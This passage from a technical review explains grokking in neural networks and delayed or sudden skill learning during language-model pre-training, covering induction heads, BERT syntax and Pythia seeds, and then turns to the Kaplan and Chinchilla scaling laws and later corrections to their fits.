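The network had therefore learned most of the rotation method before its test accuracy improved. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so a steady change in the balance between two circuits can flip many answers quickly.

Researchers could use such measures in larger models to warn them that an ability is about to appear. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. It describes grokking as the controlled setting in which this method has been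 demonstrated most completely.

### Circuit efficiency

The phases do not explain why training replaces a memorised solution that already gets every training example right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) answer this by comparing the efficiency of the two solutions. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives to each answer, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. When the classifier is correct, larger logits make it more confident and lower the loss, but they usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises.

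In this account, grokking occurs when a task has both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient by simulating two competing lookup tables. The simulation showed grokking, but the delay disappeared when both tables were learned equally fast. When the generalising table was less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell.

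Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, whereas the rotation circuit can handle new pairs without larger parameters. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. To test this, the team trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the rotation method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, but the generalising networks did not.

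The account also predicted "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full modulo-113 table and then continued training on only a subset of it. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from 100 per cent to nearly zero. As predicted, this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, because weight decay penalises both circuits and only their relative efficiency matters. This is impressive evidence because the researchers had only taken examples away, whereas networks often forget old tasks when they train on new examples.

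Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, so the network might end up with middling accuracy, which the team calls "semi-grokking". In 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended this way, one of them levelling off at 83 per cent test accuracy. This is weaker support for the theory, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, and because the team suspects that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

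The main gap in this explanation is its reliance on weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay, and they suggest that gradient descent has some other built-in bias towards the efficient circuit.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. Lazy training, in which the parameters hardly move from their starting values w₀, keeps the network's output f nearly linear in them:

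f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) then acts as a fixed set of features of the input x, and training only finds weights for them, as in linear regression. In rich training, also called feature learning, the features also change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits the training data with its random initial features, which suit the task poorly, and only later learns features that generalise.

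Their simplest example is a two-layer network learning the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. With fixed features, this takes a number of examples proportional to D², but a network that learns features can do it with a number proportional to D. For 100 inputs, that is very roughly 10,000 examples against 100. Grokking can occur when the size of the training set is between these two numbers. The test loss first rose, because the network was fitting a linear function, then fell after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs as the weights aligned with the right combination of inputs. Training used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the overall size of the weights grew.

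Multiplying the network's output by a constant α controls how lazy the training is. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. On this account, a smaller α should shorten the delay. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits and on the transformer from Nanda and colleagues, where a small enough α eliminated grokking.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a mathematical version in which the network quickly converges to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift, which would explain why it helps so much without being essential. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking happens when a network starts from a poorly chosen scale, and that a better starting scale avoids the delay.

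### The size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had earlier attributed grokking to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks with the norm held at various values. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero everywhere above some point, giving an L-shaped curve. Test loss was U-shaped, with a minimum at an intermediate norm w_c. A network that starts with a larger norm w₀ quickly finds a nearby exact fit, and then generalises only once weight decay has shrunk its weights to about w_c. If weight decay is the only force acting, this takes about

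ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and a starting norm of twice w_c, the wait is about 690 steps for λ = 1 and 6,900 for λ = 0.1. For the modulo-113 transformer, the measured time was indeed inversely proportional to λ over roughly two orders of magnitude, although its length varied with the random seed.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in ordinary tasks. They trained on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and started with unusually large weights, and test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the training set. The same method produced a less pronounced delay on film reviews and also produced grokking when the task was to predict properties of molecules. They almost eliminated grokking in the modulo-113 transformer by starting with smaller weights and keeping their norm constant.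 They argue that grokking is most dramatic in arithmetic because a poor internal representation of the numbers leaves test accuracy at chance, whereas raw images are already a decent representation.

A network can grok without its weight norm falling. The norm rose as Kumar and colleagues' networks generalised, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports modular arithmetic networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm grew. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights delay generalisation by making training lazy. Liu and colleagues had created such a delay on handwritten digits, and Kumar and colleagues removed it by lowering α without changing the initial weights.

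Recent experiments suggest that the weight norm mainly affects how quickly a network groks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, and that the choice of activation function changed only how quickly they got there. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether a network has to reach a particular norm by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The network grokked at every level they chose, but each additional 10 per cent of the usual grokking norm roughly doubled the time. A network that seems unable to generalise at a high norm may therefore just need more training. The effect changed when the network contained normalisation layers, which make its output less dependent on the scale of its weights.

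A large norm slows learning partly because an update of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. An update of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by up to about 6°, and one of length 100 by up to about 0.6°. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore focus on the effective learning rate, the size of updates relative to the size of the parameters. In a transformer trained to add modulo 117, they could trigger grokking at any point in training by raising this rate. Higher rates also changed the network's features faster, which connects the weight norm to lazy and rich training.

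### When the softmax runs out of digits

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, whereas Power and colleagues had observed grokking without any. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many failures to grok without regularisation to rounding errors.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any answer. For example, with two possible answers and logits of 2 and 0, the correct answer has probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 reduces the loss to 0.02. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimisation and found that it dominates the gradient after the training set is fitted. It delays generalisation because most of each update goes into raising the probability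 of answers that are already correct.

Eventually the network can stop learning altogether. The softmax calculates the probability of the correct answer by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so when the correct logit is about 17 above its only rival, adding the rival's exponential no longer changes the sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient through the correct answer becomes zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their runs without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and switching the softmax to 64-bit numbers let it improve for longer. With smaller datasets, which are easier to fit, collapse came sooner, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all. This probably explains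 the disagreement about regularisation, since Power and colleagues trained on 50 per cent of their table and Nanda and colleagues on 30 per cent.

Two interventions support the explanation. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without regularisation, even as the weight norm rose substantially. Removing the part of each update that points along the current weights, and so only scales them, eliminated the delay, and one transformer reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps. Similarly, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) built networks for modular addition that could not scale their internal signals without limit or vary their attention with the input, and the delay shrank or disappeared.

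This account explains why weight decay works so well, since it directly counteracts the scaling. It also explains why Kumar and colleagues didn't need it. They used squared error, which rises again if an output overshoots its target, so the loss doesn't keep falling as the logits grow. But rounding errors cannot explain why a generalising solution replaces the memorised one once learning continues, so Prieto and colleagues still need one of the other explanations for that.

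### Grokking without a neural network

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between data points. The regression example is quite contrived, with two training points, three irrelevant features and starting weights chosen to favour those features. But it has the essential elements: a complicated fit that is easy to reach, a simple fit that is harder to reach, and a penalty on complexity that slowly moves the model from the first to the second. Without the penalty, neither the regression nor the Gaussian process classifiers grokked. When Miller and colleagues added random, irrelevant bits to the inputs of small neural networks, the delay before generalisation grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

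*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression with more parameters than samples. As in the earlier regression example of double descent, gradient descent quickly fits the directions that the training samples determine. In the other directions, the random starting weights remain and worsen predictions on new data until weight decay shrinks them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.001, shrinking them tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. This model has no circuits and learns no features, so grokking does not always require a change of features.

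Grokking modular arithmetic does seem to require a change in the features a model uses. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) trained recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel model (one that predicts from similarity to the training examples) and re-weighting the inputs by how strongly they affected the result. These machines don't use gradient descent, yet they went from near-zero to perfect test accuracy on modular arithmetic as their features gradually took on the task's repeating structure. Neural networks trained on the same problems learned similarly structured features.

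### Which explanations fit together

In all of these explanations, a model quickly reaches a solution that fits the training data but does not generalise, and a slower process then moves it to one that does. Lazy training explains why the poor solution comes first, and circuit efficiency explains which solution training ends up with under weight decay. The weight norm and the growth of the logits affect whether the change happens and how long it takes.

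Explanations of grokking disagree about what is necessary for it. The claim that the weight norm must fall is wrong, because a number of networks have grokked while it rose. But Kumar and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that their results subsume past work, because ungrokking is hard to explain without something like circuit efficiency. A network that has already learned the right features has no obvious reason to abandon them when it loses some training examples. It is also still unclear what favours the generalising solution without weight decay.

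The conditions for grokking are better established than its cause. The dataset has to be large enough to determine the rule but small enough to memorise easily. The input format also matters. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by 14 random bits instead of a separate symbol, memorising became harder and the network learned modular addition without a delay. Training also has to continue for a long time on the same examples, and weight decay or the loss itself has to keep changing the model after it has fitted the data. Language-model pre-training usually lacks this repetition, although models may still learn particular skills after a delay.

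## Delayed and sudden learning inside language-model pre-training

Grokking is hard to identify in language-model pre-training. Little of the text is repeated, so the model never finishes fitting a fixed training set, and there is no matching test set for each skill. Researchers looking for grokking here first have to find substitutes for both.

### Memorisation without a test set

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They took 10,000 passages of pre-training text from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorised from the first checkpoint where its loss was below a threshold and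 stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions from the same domain.

Passages met this criterion at different times. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many passages had met it, and the number needed was higher for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. Li and colleagues then grouped passages by when the model memorised them, grouped questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched the groups by similarity of meaning. In the mathematics examples, accuracy jumped after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this "local grokking".

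The routing kept changing while the loss on memorised passages stayed flat. For each passage, the team listed the experts that together carried 70 per cent of the routing weight in each layer, then counted the edits needed to turn one passage's list into another's. After memorisation, this distance fell between passages from the same domain, which means they increasingly shared a route through the network. The distance between mathematics and code passages showed no such trend, so the change was not a general drift in routing. Each passage's routing also became more consistent from one layer to the next.

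Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, whereas the correlations for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. The strong correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the team used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report match those of four to six data points. Almost anything that changes steadily late in training would correlate strongly with accuracy over so few points.

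### Grammar with seen and unseen phrases

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses BLiMP to create a substitute for the missing test set. BLiMP is a benchmark of paired English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

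For each pair, the team extracted the shortest phrase that contains both the error and the context needed to spot it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. They trained a 60-million-parameter model three times for 2,000 steps and recorded when each group reached 80 per cent accuracy. The exposed pairs got there first:

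| Grammatical phenomenon | Example | Delay for unexposed pairs (steps) | Largest rise in one head's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 0.81 |
| Subject and verb (verb changes) | Paula references / reference | 300–500 | 0.35 |
| Subject and verb (subject changes) | students / student perform | 300–900 | 0.63 |
| Irregular past participle | the mushroom went / gone | 500–600 | 0.35 |
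| "There" as subject | there is soon / willing to | 400–500 | 0.61 |

The last column gives the increase in attention, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the word that changes to the word that determines its form. The largest increases were in a few of the model's 64 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These were mostly different heads for different phenomena. For example, one head that had attended mostly from "sketch" to "Raymond" attended strongly from "sketch" to "this" after the delay.

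When the team randomly reassigned pairs to the two groups 1,000 times, delays this long were rare. That rules out group size as the cause, but not word frequency. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway. The team also selected the five phenomena from BLiMP's 67 datasets. Most of the others were too easy, too hard or unsuited to the method, but the team dropped a sixth eligible dataset because it showed no delay.

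### Whether this is grokking

Neither result is grokking in the sense of the modular-arithmetic experiments, where the network first fitted its training examples almost perfectly. The OLMoE criterion for memorisation is much weaker. In robustness checks on the chemistry passages, the loss threshold ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4.5 to 7.4. A model at such a threshold is still choosing among several plausible tokens, so it has not memorised the text. Li and colleagues note that a passage's loss can settle before the model has read it, which must reflect what the model learned from other text.

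The sudden jumps in accuracy come partly from how the questions are grouped. If a group consists of questions that the model answers consistently from a particular checkpoint onwards, accuracy on that group is bound to jump at that checkpoint. Muckatira and colleagues add that the fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pre-training.

Their own experiment avoids the fine-tuning, but its delays are short. The unexposed pairs took roughly one and a half to four times as long as the exposed ones to reach 80 per cent, compared with a factor of about 1,000 in the best-known grokking run. Pairs also count as exposed if their phrases appear at any point in training, so the model may have mastered some of them before reading those phrases. "Delayed generalisation" is a fair description, since the model handles familiar wording before it can apply the same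 rule to unfamiliar wording. Neither study provides evidence that the model first settled on a memorised solution and then replaced it.

### How two attention heads copy a pattern

Some abilities do appear suddenly during pre-training, and the best-understood case is the induction head. This is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again (treating each word as one token):

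1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore contains the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions that contain this information and finds "Dursley".
3. It copies "Dursley" towards the output, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

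The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even a random pair that never appeared in training. It normally takes at least two layers, because the second head uses the output of the first.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 50 per cent more probability at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

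Predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book changed as this mechanism would suggest. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a head could match on the previous token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. Both could result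 from something more basic, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

Experiments on simpler tasks show the same timing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on a small artificial task dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head forms in a minimal version of the task grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would roughly quadruple the time.

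The formation of induction heads differs from grokking because the training loss improves at the same time as the ability. The model has not already fitted its data in some other way before the heads form.

### Syntax in masked language models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two linked changes during the pre-training of BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. First, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and the loss fell steeply at the same time. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, accuracy on the grammar benchmark BLiMP jumped. The order was the same in three training runs, and both jumps remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures.

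To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Attention to related words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

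Suppressing this attention pattern prevented the jump in grammatical accuracy, which suggests that these heads matter for learning grammar, although the penalty used to suppress the pattern may also have disrupted something closely related to it. But more of this attention did not help, and across 25 existing BERT models that differed only in their random seed, the strength of the pattern did not predict grammatical accuracy. The safest reading is that BERT normally learns grammar through these heads, but that their measured strength is a poor guide to a finished model's grammatical accuracy.

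With the suppression penalty in place, the model began to develop an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that change produced worse models than lifting it before or after. Lifting it early gave a small advantage, which was no longer significant after longer training.

### What changes when the random seed changes

A single training run cannot show whether the timing of a change is typical. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of models for studying such questions, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. About 45 per cent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the training data, while smaller models largely did not.

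Biderman and colleagues knew the order of the training data, so they could also test whether that order affects memorisation. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread roughly evenly across training, so moving sensitive text to the beginning would not stop a model from memorising it.

Data seen late in training did affect one behavioural tendency, gender stereotyping. The team repeated the last 7 per cent of training for four of the models, changing masculine pronouns in the data to feminine ones. All four then showed less stereotyped associations between gender and occupation on one benchmark, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched to favouring anti-stereotypical answers.

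van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changed both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. The broad course of training was very similar across seeds. Answers to benchmark questions stopped being random at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, close to the point at which induction heads form. Probes for grammatical and semantic information in the models' internal representations levelled off around step 10,000. In much smaller experiments, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports an abrupt shift from fragments to whole words around steps 230 to 250 in all five seeds.

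Individual answers were much less stable. By the end of training, agreement between two models trained from different seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means the two models choose the same option about 62 per cent of the time. A model can therefore get many questions right that another model with similar overall accuracy gets wrong, although some of the disagreement comes from guesses on questions too hard for such small models.

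Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had spikes in the loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Statistics of their parameters departed from the normal pattern well before accuracy fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computation.

### What a smooth average loss can hide

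Induction heads produce a visible bump in the loss because repeated text is common, but most skills affect far fewer tokens. If a new skill cuts the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. When a model learns many such skills at different times, the small drops add up to a smooth curve. In the grammar experiments by Muckatira and colleagues, the training loss fell smoothly from 7.59 to 4.00 while performance on different grammatical phenomena improved at different times.

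Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these changes without choosing the skills in advance. Their method splits the change in each example's loss according to the directions in which the parameters moved, then groups examples whose losses changed together along one direction. They tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, where a 1 passes to the next column. Examples of carrying made up at most 51 per cent of any group formed this way, but 97 per cent of one group formed by the new method. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that matched particular grammatical constructions.

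The method counts the sharpest bend in each curve as a breakthrough, but even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the average loss combines skills learned at different times than that models learn each skill abruptly. Either way, a smooth loss curve gives little indication of when a model acquired a particular ability or tendency, so researchers have to test for it directly at many checkpoints.

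## Scaling laws: how loss depends on model size, data and compute

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss surprisingly well from the number of parameters (N), training tokens (D) or training operations (C), although it is hard to predict when the model will acquire a particular skill. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they choose its size using a law fitted to much smaller models. For about two years, developers followed the first widely used law and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

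### From larger models to more data

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor compute held a model back, its loss followed a power law in its size:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

Every doubling of N multiplies this loss by about 0.95. The laws for data and compute have the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded from its fits that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times more compute should then make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Developers spent most of their new compute on larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

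Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after more than 400 training runs with models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as C^0.5, so with 100 times more compute, the model and the amount of training text should each be 10 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

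Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it scored 65.1 per cent against 54.4. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser and data mix. In a smaller test at 10²¹ operations, though, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, about the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, also beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen.

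### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

1. **Take the best run at each budget.** They trained models of many sizes for four different lengths each. At each of 1,500 values of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss so far. The sizes of these winners grew as C^0.50.
2. **Fix the budget and vary the size.** For each of nine budgets, they trained a range of models, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run cost the same. Very small models had too little capacity and very large ones saw too little text, so loss plotted against size formed a valley. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
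3. **Fit a formula to all the final losses.** This gave C^0.46, and it also predicts the loss of any combination of size and data.

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of finite training. The formula assumes that the model reads each token about once, and repeated text needs a different law.

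| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (nats per token) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower the size term by 0.03, but its shortage of data raises the data term by 0.09. Its loss is therefore about 0.06 nats higher, which means it gives the correct token roughly 6 per cent less probability.

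### Deriving the best split

With C = 6ND, a fixed budget determines D once N is chosen, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is roughly 100 times the reduction in loss from a 1 per cent increase in parameters, and the right side is the same for tokens. If the two sides differ, moving compute towards the one with the larger value lowers the loss. For Gopher the two sides are 0.018 and 0.070, so a small percentage increase in data would have reduced the loss about four times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters.

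Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget.

For Chinchilla, the two sides of the condition are 0.028 and 0.046, so Chinchilla was too large according to the published formula. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave an optimal size of only 40 billion parameters, whereas the first two methods gave nearly 70 billion. This disagreement came mainly from a mistake in the fitting, although Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to a slight curve in the data.

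### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the points in a published graph. They then fitted the same formula again and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new fit was much closer to the data. The original optimiser, which searched for the best constants, had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required around 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical run.

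With the new constants, the best model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, very close to Chinchilla. The published constants imply 60 to 70 tokens per parameter. The correction therefore supports Chinchilla's well-known advice but replaces the formula most often quoted for it. It also halves the predicted advantage over Gopher, to about 0.03 nats.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also tested the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ from those implied by the described architectures by up to 15 per cent. When they refitted the law with three different counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Adding a fixed number to every model's parameter count, or subtracting one, had a larger effect, because the best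 ratio then changed with the compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had made an error of roughly this kind.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Two studies found that the learning-rate schedule explains little of the difference between the results of Kaplan and colleagues and those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to the schedule, which was a reasonable guess. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss after a few billion tokens, the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than that of a short run with its own schedule.

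Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the old result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their results on web text:

| Set-up | Exponent a for model size | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
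| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 before a correction for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small share of the compute in a large model but up to about 90 per cent in the smallest ones, so leaving it out of the count can inflate the scaling exponent. Suppose the best model size grows from 10 million to 100 million parameters when compute rises 100-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses half of the small model's parameters and compute but none of the large model's, size seems to grow 20-fold and compute 200-fold, and the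 exponent rises to 0.57.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues made it last about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. Small models would ideally have finished training before then, so they needed extra tokens to complete warm-up. This made small models appear to need more data than they do, so the amount of data needed seemed to grow slowly with scale.

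Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and considered only the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In their own tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the schedule hardly affected it. The two studies weight the causes differently, since Porian and colleagues also needed the warm-up and optimiser corrections. But both found that errors confined to small models had distorted the advice for models hundreds of times larger.

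### How far the law can be trusted

Even careful fits to the same data can give very different predictions when extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute tested. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread comes from imperfect searches for the best fit, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

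The form of the equation may also be wrong. Because it adds the size and data terms, it implies that more text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models benefit more. They added one constant, k, which links the two terms:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The revised formula reduced the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. For runs well beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on one set of runs but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on another. The original formula was least accurate when the model was very large or very small relative to the amount of data. At the largest compute budgets, the two formulas' estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by up to a factor of 100.

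Several methods and datasets support the claim that model size and data should grow at similar rates, so it is fairly secure. The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is less general. Besiroglu and colleagues mention results from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio.

### Training small models for longer than is optimal

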